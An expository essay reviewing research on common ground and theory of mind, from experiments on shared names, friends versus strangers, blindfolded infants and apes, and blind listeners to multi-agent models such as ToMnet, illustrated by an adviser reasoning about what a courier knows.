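Using a private name is worth the risk if the harm from confusion is less than three times the effort saved when overlap is high, or less than a third of the effort saved when overlap is low. A high-overlap speaker would therefore use more private names than a low-overlap speaker, even if both were equally considerate and equally forgetful.

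Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus repeated the experiment and got the same basic results, but they also looked at how speakers used the names. Speakers mostly used a shared name alone. They rarely used a private name, and when they did, they nearly always described the shape immediately afterwards, as in "the Inta, the yellow thing that looks like a worm". They seem to have planned the description, since they didn't wait for the partner to look confused before adding it. A speaker who had mistaken a private name for a shared one would have had no reason to add a description.

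This is good evidence that the speakers tracked individual names, and it weakens the case that high overlap had kept them from noticing the difference. It doesn't show that the private names were harmless, because an unfamiliar word can confuse a listener even when an explanation follows.

Heller and colleagues thought that speakers might say a private name to teach it to their partners for later use. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016) summarise a follow-up in *What's in a Name?* in which the experimenters told people that each item would come up only once, so there was no reason to teach its name. Even so, speakers added private names to their descriptions more often than before. They also did so more often when they had learned the shared names separately from their partners, which suggests that people combine a name with a description when they are unsure what the other person knows.

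Gorman and colleagues directly tested speakers' memory of which names they shared with their partners. They taught names for cartoon monsters and robots to 30 pairs of people who already knew each other. After the game, the speakers could say with 97% accuracy which names they had learned with their partners and which they had learned alone. During the game, they rarely used a private name by itself, and their partners clicked on the right picture 99% of the time. The pairs had learned the shared names sitting together, so the speakers could remember their partners being there. An adviser at the depot similarly remembers that the decision-maker was there at noon and the courier was not.

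### Friends, spouses and strangers

Overlap in a list of names is a very limited kind of shared experience. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2011) compared people who had a real history together with people who had none. The first experiment used the director task, in which a "director" and a listener sit on opposite sides of a grid of 16 slots. The listener can see into every slot, but screens block the director's view of five of them. The director asks the listener to move "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse that both can see. One of the blocked slots holds a toy mouse that only the listener can see, and the listener has to ignore it to respond correctly.

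The experimenters made sure that listeners knew what the director could see. Each listener practised both roles, and the experimenter explained that the director would never ask for a hidden object. Listeners also put the toy mouse in its slot themselves. Any mistake was therefore a failure to apply theory of mind, because listeners knew what the director could see but did not use that knowledge.

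Half of the 96 listeners worked with a friend and half with a stranger. The researchers dropped 16 pairs who didn't rate themselves as clearly close or clearly unacquainted. A head-mounted camera tracked the listeners' eyes.

| What listeners did | With a friend | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the hidden object at least once | 63% | 65% |
| Reached for and moved the hidden object | 24% | 15% |

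Listeners in both groups considered the wrong object about equally often, but those working with friends took longer to reject it and more often failed to reject it at all. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people assume a friend sees things as they do, and so make less effort to correct their first impression.

The difference in reaching is about half a standard deviation, which is respectable for such an experiment, but the estimate is rough. Based on the reported test statistic, the data are compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 17 percentage points. Listeners avoided the mistake three times out of four even with a friend.

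Two further experiments studied speakers, one with 60 students in pairs who knew each other well and the other with 24 couples who had been married for 14 years on average. Speakers read out ambiguous phrases while trying to convey one of four meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express irritation at lateness, friendly interest, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. The friend or spouse and two strangers each picked the meaning they thought the speaker intended. After ten phrases, the speaker guessed how many each listener had got right.

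Speakers expected their friends and spouses to do much better than the strangers. Friends did only slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no reliable difference between spouses and strangers. Both spouses were also more confident about communicating with each other than with the strangers, but their confidence didn't predict their success. The study had only twelve sessions of married couples, so it could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. The finding that speakers expected a larger advantage than they got is more secure, because it appeared in both samples.

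Savitsky and colleagues do not claim that closeness makes communication worse. Friends may feel freer to ask what someone meant. When two people do share an outlook, assuming so is quick and usually right. A chef and a sous-chef, for example, may understand each other from a raised eyebrow. Problems arise when people overestimate how much they share or carry the assumption into an unfamiliar subject. An adviser who fully shares the decision-maker's history is in a position like the chef's with the sous-chef.

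Friends differ from strangers in more than what they know. For example, they like each other and often belong to the same groups. *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021), a follow-up on the closeness-communication bias, examines two of these differences, group membership and shared experience.

Friendship is also hard to assign at random. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, avoided this problem by varying how close the speaker's language was to the listeners' own. They randomly assigned 116 Italians to hear ambiguous sentences in either Spanish or a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu. The listeners got a translation of each sentence, so they only had to work out which of four things the speaker meant by it. They then said whether they thought they had chosen correctly.

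With Spanish, the Italians were right 40% of the time and thought they were right 80% of the time. With the Chinese dialect, they were right 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, and thought they were right 54% of the time. They understood the Spanish speakers better but overestimated their understanding by more (40 percentage points against 28). In a second study, 296 Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding of the Chinese dialect by 53 points and of Spanish by 45, though they were no more accurate with the dialect. These differences in overestimation are about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the effect of friendship on reaching for the hidden object.

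The way Ren and colleagues asked the question may distort the percentages. A listener who thinks each answer is 60% likely to be right would reply "yes" every time and appear to claim a perfect score. The comparison between languages is more informative, and a separate seven-point rating of confidence shows the same pattern. The comparison suggests that familiarity can raise confidence more than understanding, even without friendship. But sharing a language family differs greatly from sharing a history, so this only indirectly supports the idea that an adviser's shared experience would have the same effect.

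### Anchoring and the curse of knowledge

The eye movements in the director task fit the account by Epley and colleagues, in which people start from their own view and adjust it. Listeners working with friends looked at the hidden toy about as often as other listeners did, but were slower to correct themselves. Closeness therefore seems to have affected the adjustment rather than the starting point, since a change in the starting point should have made them look at the toy more often.

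The remedy depends on where the adjustment fails. An adviser that hasn't thought about the courier may need only a reminder that she was away at noon. An adviser that starts to adjust but stops too early needs a reason to continue, such as a question about exactly how she could have heard the news.

Being aware of the difference isn't always enough, though. Lau and colleagues (2022) report in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* that Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Chinese, even after the experimenters told them that the Americans knew no Chinese. The speakers gave too much weight to meanings that were clear to themselves.

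This is an example of the curse of knowledge. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber used that name in 1989 for their finding that better-informed people could not fully ignore what they knew when estimating the judgements of less-informed people. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus partly defend this tendency on the grounds that people usually talk to others fairly similar to themselves, especially in experiments on pairs of students, so their own knowledge is a reasonable first estimate of a partner's. Like the statistical case for projection, this defence depends on the other person being typical of the group one has in mind. It also justifies only the first estimate, which people should revise substantially if told that their listener speaks no Chinese.

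Other researchers doubt that people start from their own perspective. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, point to experiments in which a listener could see two glasses and the speaker could see only one. When the speaker mentioned the glass, listeners quickly settled on the one that both could see. On a strictly egocentric account, they should have had difficulty before considering what the speaker could see.

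Heller and Brown-Schmidt propose that people represent their own perspective and the other person's separately, and continuously compare the two for similarities and differences. An adviser built this way would represent both its own belief that the bridge is down and the courier's belief that it is standing, without having to start from one and work towards the other.

The two accounts are closer than they sound, because in both, people use what they know about a partner's view, but imperfectly. Savitsky's listeners looked at the wrong object in most trials but usually moved the right one. This could mean that they began egocentrically and then corrected themselves, or that they weighed both perspectives at once and sometimes favored their own.

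Heller and Brown-Schmidt also point out that experimenters have studied how people handle information that their partner lacks, but have overlooked how people estimate what their partner privately knows. The director task has this limitation because the listener can see everything the director can see and more. The courier may well know things that nobody at the depot does, such as that a farmer upstream has a boat. An adviser that estimated the courier's knowledge by taking its own and removing only what it knows about the bridge would wrongly assume that the courier knows nothing the adviser doesn't.

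### From the partner to someone else

The errors so far have been about the partner someone shares knowledge with. For the depot, it matters more whether sharing everything with the decision-maker makes the adviser careless about the courier.

Savitsky and colleagues' explanation suggests that carelessness with a close partner needn't carry over to other people. They think people relax with a friend because they presume that this particular person thinks as they do, and stay alert with a stranger. If so, an adviser would be most careless about a courier it felt close to, however close it was to the decision-maker. But their listeners didn't switch from a friend to a stranger, so the experiment can't show whether habits formed with one partner persist with the next.

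Studies of how people name abstract figures come closer to testing this. In these studies, which Heller and Brown-Schmidt review, pairs repeatedly sort geometric shapes called tangrams, which have no ordinary names. Speakers start with long descriptions and shorten them over several rounds to something like "the climbing woman". With a new partner, they use longer descriptions again, but not as long as the first ones, and they often keep the idea of a climbing woman. They seem to carry over some of what they established with the old partner. Gorman and colleagues note that people who weren't part of the original exchange find such shortened expressions hard to understand, so the new partner may have trouble with what is carried over.

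Some of the shortening could be skill, since anyone who has described a figure several times knows which features to mention. Still, an adviser should probably check its messages to the courier for shorthand it developed with the decision-maker. For example, the courier may not understand "Use the old landing" even if the adviser and decision-maker both do.

In their second experiment, Gorman and colleagues changed partners in a more controlled way. Some speakers learned the shared names with a third person and then played the game with someone else, who had learned the same names separately. Others learned all the names alone. Everyone knew which names the partner in the game had been taught.

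Speakers who had learned the names with their eventual partner later told shared names from private ones with 98% accuracy, compared with 96% for those who had learned with a third person and 91% for those who had learned alone. Speakers who had learned with the partner used private names without a description least often, and those who had learned alone did so most often. In the later version that Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus describe, speakers who had learned with a third person avoided this mistake nearly as well as those who had learned with the partner, but they added descriptions much more often, even to names the new partner knew.

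These speakers became more cautious with the new partner rather than assuming the new partner was just like the old one, even though both partners had learned exactly the same names. The experiment did not test the case that matters most at the depot, in which the new partner has learned a different set of names. Speakers who assumed the second partner knew the same names as the first would then use names the second had never heard, without explaining them, and an experimenter could count these.

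People can also estimate what a stranger knows without having shared anything with her. Achim, Fossard and colleagues (2015), in *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge*, asked forty people to describe ten film characters to a woman in her twenties so that she could put pictures of them in order. Participants gave more information about characters she was unlikely to know, such as Don Vito Corleone, than about those she probably knew, such as Harry Potter. They had to judge her knowledge separately for each picture, and the analysis controlled for their own knowledge of the films. Participants who did better on a separate theory-of-mind test adjusted their descriptions more, but this correlation can't show that one ability produced the other.

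The woman could also ask for more detail, as in most real conversations. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus found that people can even learn what a partner knows from the partner's choice of words. In one of their experiments, two people who had memorised every name in an invented game estimated more accurately which names less experienced players knew by noticing how those players referred to its creatures. An adviser on the telephone to the courier could get a similar clue if she mentioned the bridge as though it were still there. An adviser that only discusses her with the decision-maker gets no such clues.

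The most direct evidence on judging a third party comes from Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*. Speakers said ambiguous sentences to a listener and estimated whether the listener had understood. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, there were 40 pairs, and when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong nearly half the time. Keysar and Henly also told other people what the speaker meant, then had them overhear the sentences and judge whether the listener had understood. These overhearers didn't systematically overestimate how often the listener understood.

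The overhearer's position resembles the adviser's. Like the speaker, the overhearer knows the intended meaning and has to judge a listener who doesn't. If knowing the meaning were enough to cause the error, speakers and overhearers should have made it equally. Keysar and Henly conclude that speakers overestimate how clearly their own delivery conveys what they mean. This fits less well with Camerer and colleagues' finding that informed people misjudge uninformed ones, but the tasks differ, since it is easier to tell whether a sentence is ambiguous when someone else has said it.

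The overhearers had only been told the speaker's meaning and had no long history with the speaker, so the result doesn't show how well an adviser with years of shared experience would do. It does suggest that an adviser would judge the clarity of someone else's message better than that of its own. If the decision-maker drafts "Change of plan, go the other way" and asks whether the courier will understand, the adviser may well notice that she won't. If the adviser had written the message, it would be more likely to think it was clear.

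## Experiments on whether first-hand experience is needed

An adviser that has always worked beside the decision-maker may never have been where other people stand. Suppose a road-mender was working behind a tall mesh fence on the riverbank when the bridge fell. The fence looks solid from the depot, but someone standing close behind it can see the river through the mesh. An adviser that had once stood there would realise that he probably saw the collapse, while one that had only seen the fence from the depot would probably assume he didn't.

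Psychologists have tested this kind of inference with blindfolds. They have also compared people whose lives differ much more, such as blind and sighted people, to find out whether going through something helps people understand others who have been through it. The participants didn't have to give advice, so the results apply to only one part of advising, understanding an agent whose experience the adviser may not share.

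### Blindfolds and barriers

When a blindfolded adult turns her head towards a toy, one-year-olds tend to look where she is facing, as though she could see it. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tried to correct this mistake by letting infants find out what a blindfold does. In a game lasting about seven minutes, an experimenter held a black cloth in front of the eyes of 32 infants, blocking their view of a toy. Another 32 played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and 32 more only handled the cloth as it lay on the table. An adult then put on an opaque blindfold and turned four times towards one of two objects. Each time, infants scored one point for looking at the same object as the adult, minus one for the other object and zero for neither.

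By eighteen months, infants normally know that blindfolds block vision. In a second experiment, Meltzoff and Brooks gave 24 infants of that age a trick cloth that looked opaque but was transparent close up. Another group of 24 had an opaque cloth held in front of their eyes, and a third group of 24 handled the cloth on the table.

| Infant's experience with the cloth | Average score at 12 months | Average score at 18 months |
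|---|---|---|
| It blocked the infant's view | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The infant could see through it | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| The infant only handled it on the table | 0.56 | 0.33 |

At both ages, the gap between infants who could see through the cloth and those who couldn't is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, although the scores are low for a scale that runs up to 4. The trick cloth is the more informative case because infants don't encounter blindfolds that look opaque but aren't in ordinary life, so the training can't just have sped up something they were about to learn anyway.

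A later experiment combined the trick blindfold with a false-belief test. Thirty-six eighteen-month-old infants first tried either an opaque or a trick blindfold. They then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand box while a woman looked on. The woman put on what looked like the same blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When she removed the blindfold, an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked, as a measure of where they expected her to reach. Of the 18 who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first towards the left-hand box, where she would wrongly think the toy still was. Only 6 of the 18 who had worn the trick blindfold did so. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) used this experiment as a model for its own.

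Kano and colleagues gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans similar experience with a cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and see-through at close range for the other 24, but both versions looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which an ape-like character hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. The man went behind the barrier, and the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached out between the boxes, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object than at the other box. The apes that knew it as see-through had no preference.

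The difference in looking time between the groups was moderate (a correlation of 0.39) and was based on 30 animals, because the other 17 didn't look at either box. Kano and colleagues also measured which box the animals looked at first, and the groups didn't differ on that measure. Only one of the two measures gave the predicted result, so the finding is only suggestive.

### Could they just be reading behaviour?

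In an ordinary false-belief test, an ape could succeed by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. It might have learned this by watching people, without understanding anything about their thoughts. The blindfold and barrier experiments make that explanation much less plausible. Both groups watch the same video, so a rule based only on the actor's visible behaviour would produce the same expectation in both. The apes had also never seen anyone else use the barrier, so they couldn't have learned how people behave around it.

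Kano and colleagues set out a reply that critics can make. While playing with the barrier, the ape may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight. It could then apply a slightly longer rule, that people search for things in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. Meltzoff and Brooks had already considered similar explanations for infants. An infant might project its own experience of darkness onto the adult, learn a property of the cloth, or learn the abstract relation that a viewer can't see an object if the cloth is between them. They favour the last explanation, and argue that even the simplest one requires the infant to learn how an object affects its own seeing and apply that to someone else.

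In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, the philosopher Marta Halina argues that this dispute is a version of a general sceptical puzzle about theories that refer to unobservable things. Whatever such a theory predicts, a sceptic can always link the observations directly to the outcome and leave out the unobservable step in between.

For an adviser, which of these readings is right often makes no practical difference. If it knows that people can see through the mesh fence, it will correctly conclude that the road-mender saw the river, whether it imagines his view or draws a straight line on a map. The difference would matter if he saw the bridge fall and mistook it for, say, a planned demolition. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns only an object's location, which an animal could handle by tracking where someone last encountered the object.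 They say researchers need to test false beliefs about what an object is.

Heyes (2014) reviewed more than twenty infant experiments in *False belief in infancy* and objected that general processes of attention and memory could explain their results. As Kano and colleagues summarise her argument about the blindfold study, infants who knew the trick blindfold may have found it less distracting and so been more likely to notice the puppet taking the toy away. Infants who missed this would look at the left-hand box because they thought the toy was still there. Kano and colleagues checked for this in apes and found that the two groups did not differ in how much attention they paid to the object's movements or to the barrier. Heyes (2015) nevertheless recommends the method as one way to make research on animal mindreading more rigorous.

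The bigger worry is whether anticipatory looking is a reliable measure. According to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, the original study behind this method reported data from only 20 infants, 10 in each of two conditions. Kano and colleagues say that later attempts with people have mostly reproduced one condition and not the other. They deliberately used the condition that had failed, and got the expected result in apes. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) pooled data from many laboratories to test a simpler question, whether people's eye movements distinguish an agent who knows something from one who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers did not do so in the predicted way, even though toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated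 simple goal-directed actions. The toddler result makes it harder to trust what the much smaller blindfold studies found in infants.

### Having the experience and using it

An animal can learn how a barrier affects its own view and still not apply this to anyone else. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) let pet dogs explore two tunnels of different colours, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque one. To check what the dogs had learned, an experimenter then made chopping noises out of sight behind the tunnels. Of 32 dogs, 23 went first to the tunnel they could see through.

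The experimenter then looked down one tunnel or the other towards a bucket at the far end. The dogs looked first to the side she was facing on 60% of trials, which is better than chance, but whether she could see the bucket made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal food that the experimenter had forbidden. They hesitated longer when she was in the room, but they didn't start with the food she couldn't see.

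The dogs may have understood more about what the experimenter could see than these results suggest. She had placed the buckets herself, so she knew what was behind the opaque screen, and in the second experiment the dogs could go on to steal both pieces of food. Chimpanzees have also done better in some tasks than in others. In earlier work that Lonardo and colleagues describe, chimpanzees ignored whether a person's mask was see-through when deciding whether to follow her gaze, but considered whether the lids of boxes were see-through when stealing food from them. Still, the dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through when they wanted to watch someone, but did not use this knowledge when what mattered was what she could see. An adviser that had stood behind the mesh fence could likewise fail to use that experience when reasoning about what someone else can see.

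Adults can manage without first-hand experience. Rothmaler, Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, ran two experiments with 234 adults in all. In the first, which was online, participants never touched a blindfold. They read which colour was transparent and which was opaque. Before they could begin, they had to work out correctly at least three times what a wearer could see. For such a deliberate judgement, a sentence of description replaced the infants' seven-minute game. At the depot, someone could simply tell the adviser that the fence is see-through.

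The participants were worse at using this knowledge spontaneously. They watched an object move from one box to another while a woman wore one of the blindfolds, and then pressed a button to show where the object appeared. If they were tracking her belief without being asked, they should have reacted faster when the object unexpectedly appeared where she thought it was. In the online experiment, the data were about seven times more likely if there was no such effect than if there was one. In another task, participants indicated which box she reached for, and their own knowledge of the object's location affected how quickly they responded. Adults in Schuwerk and colleagues' study did distinguish knowledge from ignorance spontaneously, but the methods differ. Rothmaler and colleagues suggest that people may not track beliefs automatically when they have to infer them from their own experience.

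### Blind and sighted people

Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler (2023), in *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, studied people who have perceived the world differently for years, whereas a blindfold changes one thing for a few minutes. They compared 29 people with severe visual impairments, 14 of them totally blind and 19 impaired from birth, with 27 sighted people of similar ages. Everyone listened to forty stories of ten to fifteen seconds each, half by narrators with impaired vision and half by sighted narrators. After each story, they chose one of three statements about it. Some questions required them to infer what the narrator thought, and others a fact.

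Landmann and colleagues found that listeners had no reliable overall advantage with narrators like themselves, either in answering the questions or in how strongly the stories affected their own mood. Each group should have had this advantage if people need to share an experience to understand it. Accuracy averaged 78% on the questions about thoughts and 73% on those about facts. How familiar a listener found a situation was almost unrelated to whether they answered correctly (a correlation of 0.01).

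The one clear exception was that listeners with impaired vision did about 0.9 standard deviations worse than sighted listeners on emotionally neutral stories by sighted narrators. They had as much difficulty with questions about facts as with questions about thoughts, so they probably lacked background knowledge rather than the ability to reason about minds. The neutral stories tended to concern particular jobs, hobbies and routines, while the sad ones more often dealt with loss, failure or illness, which everyone knows something about. By the same reasoning, an adviser that has never left the depot might understand that the courier is upset about a wasted trip but not realise that she can't take a loaded bicycle on the ferry.

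The sighted listeners showed no matching weakness with stories by visually impaired narrators, but Landmann and colleagues point out that the questions about those stories were easier (81% correct against 70%), which could have hidden one. With 56 participants, they could also have missed a modest overall benefit from shared experience, and the data slightly favoured one. Sighted researchers finalised the stories and actors read them, so a correct answer meant matching the script rather than a real person's thoughts.

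The listeners also had a great advantage over the adviser at the depot, because the narrators told them what had happened. The study therefore shows that people can follow an account of an unfamiliar life, but not that they could have predicted it. This is encouraging for an adviser that can telephone the courier, but one that has to guess what her day has been like has a harder task.

People may not even need memories of their own lives to make some of these judgements. *Individualized Theory of Mind (iToM)* (Ciaramelli, Bernardi and Moscovitch, 2013) discusses two people with amnesia who had lost most of their autobiographical memory but performed normally on standard theory-of-mind tests, including one that involved spotting when someone has unintentionally said something hurtful. General knowledge, such as knowing that people don't like to be told they look old, may be enough for that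 test.

Ciaramelli and colleagues suspected that memory matters more for understanding a particular individual. They had 29 people read the life stories of two characters, one always unlucky in love and the other always unlucky at work. Participants later read scenes in which someone made a tactless remark to one of these characters or to a stranger. They reported more sympathy for the character unlucky in love when the remark was about relationships, and for the character unlucky at work when it was about a job. The effect was stronger in people who remembered more of the life stories. Knowing the characters changed participants' judgements, but the study doesn't show that it improved them. Participants were no better at detecting the tactless remarks, and there was no correct answer about how hurt a fictional person felt. They learned about the characters' pasts entirely by reading, which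 an adviser can do without having shared those pasts.

### "I've been there too"

People who have been through something often feel they understand others in the same position. Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, showed 33 students pictures of strangers in physical pain, in grief or in no pain. The 18 who had lost someone close to them gave higher ratings than the other 15 for how well they could imagine the grieving strangers' situation. But the students were rating their own understanding, and nobody checked it with the people in the pictures.

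In *Giving Birth to Empathy*, Hodges and colleagues (2010) recorded new mothers talking about their experience and showed the recordings to women who were new mothers themselves, were pregnant for the first time or had never been pregnant. The viewers tried to infer what the mothers had been thinking, and the researchers compared their answers with the mothers' own reports. Viewers who had recently had a child felt more concern for the mothers but were little better at inferring their thoughts.

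This fits the statistics of projection, since someone who has had a baby knows how one person reacted to it, and the woman on the recording may have reacted quite differently. An adviser that had once been stranded at the river would likewise know about one stranded traveller. Knowing where the ferry lands and how often it runs would be useful, but those are facts about the river, which a timetable would also provide. Ren and colleagues found that familiarity can raise confidence more than it raises understanding, so such an adviser has reason to be careful, because it may be less inclined to ask.

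### Imagining and asking

First-hand experience adds little accuracy. Deliberately imagining another person's perspective did not consistently help either in the 25 experiments reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018). The researchers told some participants to take another person's perspective and then measured how accurately they judged that person. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling genuine smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting a spouse's opinions and preferred activities. Most people expected the instruction to help, but accuracy was if anything slightly lower overall, while confidence sometimes rose.

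The instruction made people less egocentric, but what they used in place of their own view was no more accurate. Suppose the adviser would wait 20 minutes for a ferry and the courier would wait an hour. If the adviser bases its guess on what it would do, it guesses 20 minutes, which is 40 minutes too short. If it tries to see things her way, remembers that she is patient and guesses 100 minutes, its guess is 40 minutes too long.

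In the final experiment, people became more accurate when they could learn the other person's views by talking to them, but not when they only tried to imagine those views. Eyal and colleagues conclude that understanding someone better generally takes new information. For the adviser at the depot, that means telephoning the courier if it can.

Imagination may still be useful despite these results. The experiments compared people who received the instruction with people who didn't, and many in the second group were probably already considering the other person's perspective. The tasks also mostly concerned feelings and tastes, which are hard to work out from a distance. A reminder to consider the courier's position might be enough for the adviser to realise that the courier hasn't heard about the bridge, but it would help much less with judging how long the courier is willing to wait for a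 ferry.

### Someone else's problem

An adviser may also reason differently from the decision-maker simply because the problem isn't its own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named the effect after the biblical king who advised others wisely but managed his own life badly. In one experiment, they asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. They then assessed how wisely people reasoned, based on whether they recognised the limits of their knowledge, looked for compromise, considered how things might change and took other people's perspectives into account.

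Across three experiments with 693 participants, people reasoned more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. The difference was similar for adults aged 20 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. This is the most direct evidence that the adviser's role might help even when the adviser has the same information as the decision-maker, especially because the measure of wise reasoning included considering other perspectives. For example, a decision-maker who has promised a customer the parcel may be too annoyed at the courier's silence to wonder what she knows, while an adviser who has made no promise may find it easier to consider this.

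But the participants considered imagined situations, and the researchers scored how they reasoned, not whether they were right about anyone's beliefs or whether their advice would have worked. An adviser also isn't always distanced from the problem. If it recommended the courier's route that morning, it may be as defensive about the parcel as the decision-maker is.

The benefit also doesn't require a second person. When Grossmann and Kross told people to think about their own problem as an outsider would, participants reasoned about as wisely as they did about a friend's problem. A decision-maker without an adviser could try asking what they would tell a colleague whose courier had gone quiet.

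## Agents trained in simulated worlds

The people in the experiments so far had years of experience with others that experimenters could not remove. A simulated agent has only the experience its designers give it. They can train it with one partner or many, in one room or billions of different ones, and then pair it with an agent whose experience was different. The agents in these studies predict what another agent will do or act alongside it, but they don't give advice. The results therefore concern the reasoning an adviser needs, not whether it would use that reasoning when giving advice.

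### Learning about others by watching them

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early design called ToMnet, a neural network that only watches other agents and predicts what they will do. The agents move around a gridworld, a small map of squares with walls and a few coloured objects. In most of the experiments, each agent has a favourite object.

The network has three parts. The first condenses records of an agent's actions in earlier mazes into a few numbers that describe its character. The second condenses the agent's actions so far in the current maze into a description of its present state of mind. The third combines both descriptions with the map to predict the agent's next moves. In training, the network predicts the behavior of many agents and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. It comes to store what the agents have in common in its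 weights and what is specific to each agent in the descriptions.

What the agents have in common serves as a prior. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed this with agents that move at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five possible actions. In one population, nearly every agent had a single move that it repeated almost all the time. In another, the agents were erratic. If an agent has made a particular move k times in n observations, the ideal estimate of the chance that it makes that move next is:

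estimate = (k + α) / (n + 5α)

This is the urn formula with five colours and an adjustable prior, where α is 0.01 for the creatures of habit and 3 for the erratic agents. After seeing an agent step left once, an observer used to creatures of habit should put the chance of another left step at 96%, while an observer used to erratic agents should put it at 25%. The trained networks came close to these ideal estimates. Networks trained on one population predicted new agents from that population better than agents from another, and a network trained on both predicted both well.

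Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a version of the Sally-Anne test. The agents could see only two squares in each direction, and they had to visit a marked square before going to their favourite object. When an agent reached the marked square, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. If they swapped out of its sight, the agent still headed for where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet received the whole map, including the swap, and correctly predicted that the agent would go to the old place.

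The network had no built-in rule about what agents can see. It learned the pattern even when no objects were swapped during its training, probably because it had observed many agents with limited sight searching for things that were visible on its own map. An adviser might similarly learn to allow for false beliefs by watching people who merely lack information. The network overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents. This resembles an egocentric error, but a network that had only learned an imprecise limit to the agents' vision would make the same mistake.

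Training only on agents that could see the whole map would not have required the network to learn any of this. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained such a version to infer agents' goals, but they don't report testing it on agents with limited sight. Their results with random agents suggest that it would predict a newcomer's actions as if the newcomer could also see everything, until it had observed the newcomer for a while. An adviser that had observed only the decision-maker would be in the same position when it first had to predict the courier's actions.

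ToMnet also never had to model an agent that had information the network lacked, a problem Rabinowitz and colleagues leave for later work. To make the network output an agent's beliefs explicitly, they had to train it on reports of those beliefs taken from the agents themselves. The adviser could get such reports only by asking the courier.

### Using oneself as the model

An agent that has seen few others could use itself as the model instead. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) designed such an agent in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for games in which each player has a hidden goal. Its network takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal, and produces an action. The agent improves its guess by inverse planning, using itself as the planner. It runs the same network from the other player's position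 and adjusts the guessed goal to make the move that player just made as likely as possible.

In one of their games, two players collect coins of three colours from a grid, and each is secretly assigned a colour. Both receive the same reward:

reward = (coins of the first player's colour)² + (coins of the second player's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Players score poorly if they collect whichever coins are nearby. Three coins of each colour score 9 + 9 − 9 = 9, while four of each assigned colour and none of the third score 16 + 16 = 32. Each player therefore needs to work out its partner's colour early. The self-modelling agents scored higher than both agents with no model of the partner and agents that learned a separate network to predict the partner's moves.

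The game suited the method because both players saw the whole board and had trained in the same way, so an agent had to infer only its partner's goal. The design gives the agent no way to represent a partner's false belief. Suppose the courier heads for the river because she doesn't know that the bridge is down. The agent infers her goal by working out which goal would lead it to do the same. Since it can see that the bridge is down, it may conclude that she wants to look at the wreckage. It would also misread a partner who planned differently, because it would attribute her unusual route to her goal rather than to her way of planning.

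ToMnet could learn about either kind of partner, given enough examples. An adviser with a narrow shared history lacks those examples. Using itself as a model of other agents is therefore an attractive alternative, but it works only while those agents resemble the adviser.

### Reusing first-person experience

One way to repair the self-modelling design would be to add beliefs, so that the agent works out what someone else believes from how it forms its own beliefs. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda tested this in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, using a game based on experiments with chimpanzees. A large treat and a small treat go into two of five boxes, and the boxes may then change places. A stronger opponent takes the box where it believes the large treat is, and the player has to pick the best box left. At some steps the opponent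 can't see, so it may not know about a treat or may be wrong about where it is.

Their program has separate parts for what the player sees, believes and chooses, and matching parts for the opponent. When every part used hand-written rules, the program made the right choice every time. The researchers then replaced individual parts with small neural networks, trained the program on a limited range of games and tested it on the full range.

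One training set contained only games with no opponent or a fully informed one. This is close to the adviser's experience at the depot, where the only other agent it has encountered has seen everything that matters. The part that perceived treats for the player carried over almost perfectly to games with mistaken opponents, but the part that judged when the opponent could see did not. Programs that had to learn this second part from the simpler games chose correctly only 40–52% of the time against opponents with mistaken or otherwise unfamiliar beliefs, compared with 20% for random choice. Training only with fully informed opponents cannot correct a network that always represents the opponent as seeing, because this produces no errors in those games.

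When Michelson and colleagues added games in which the opponent had missed one or both treats, the part that inferred the opponent's beliefs also carried over to the harder games, but the part that judged the opponent's vision still didn't.

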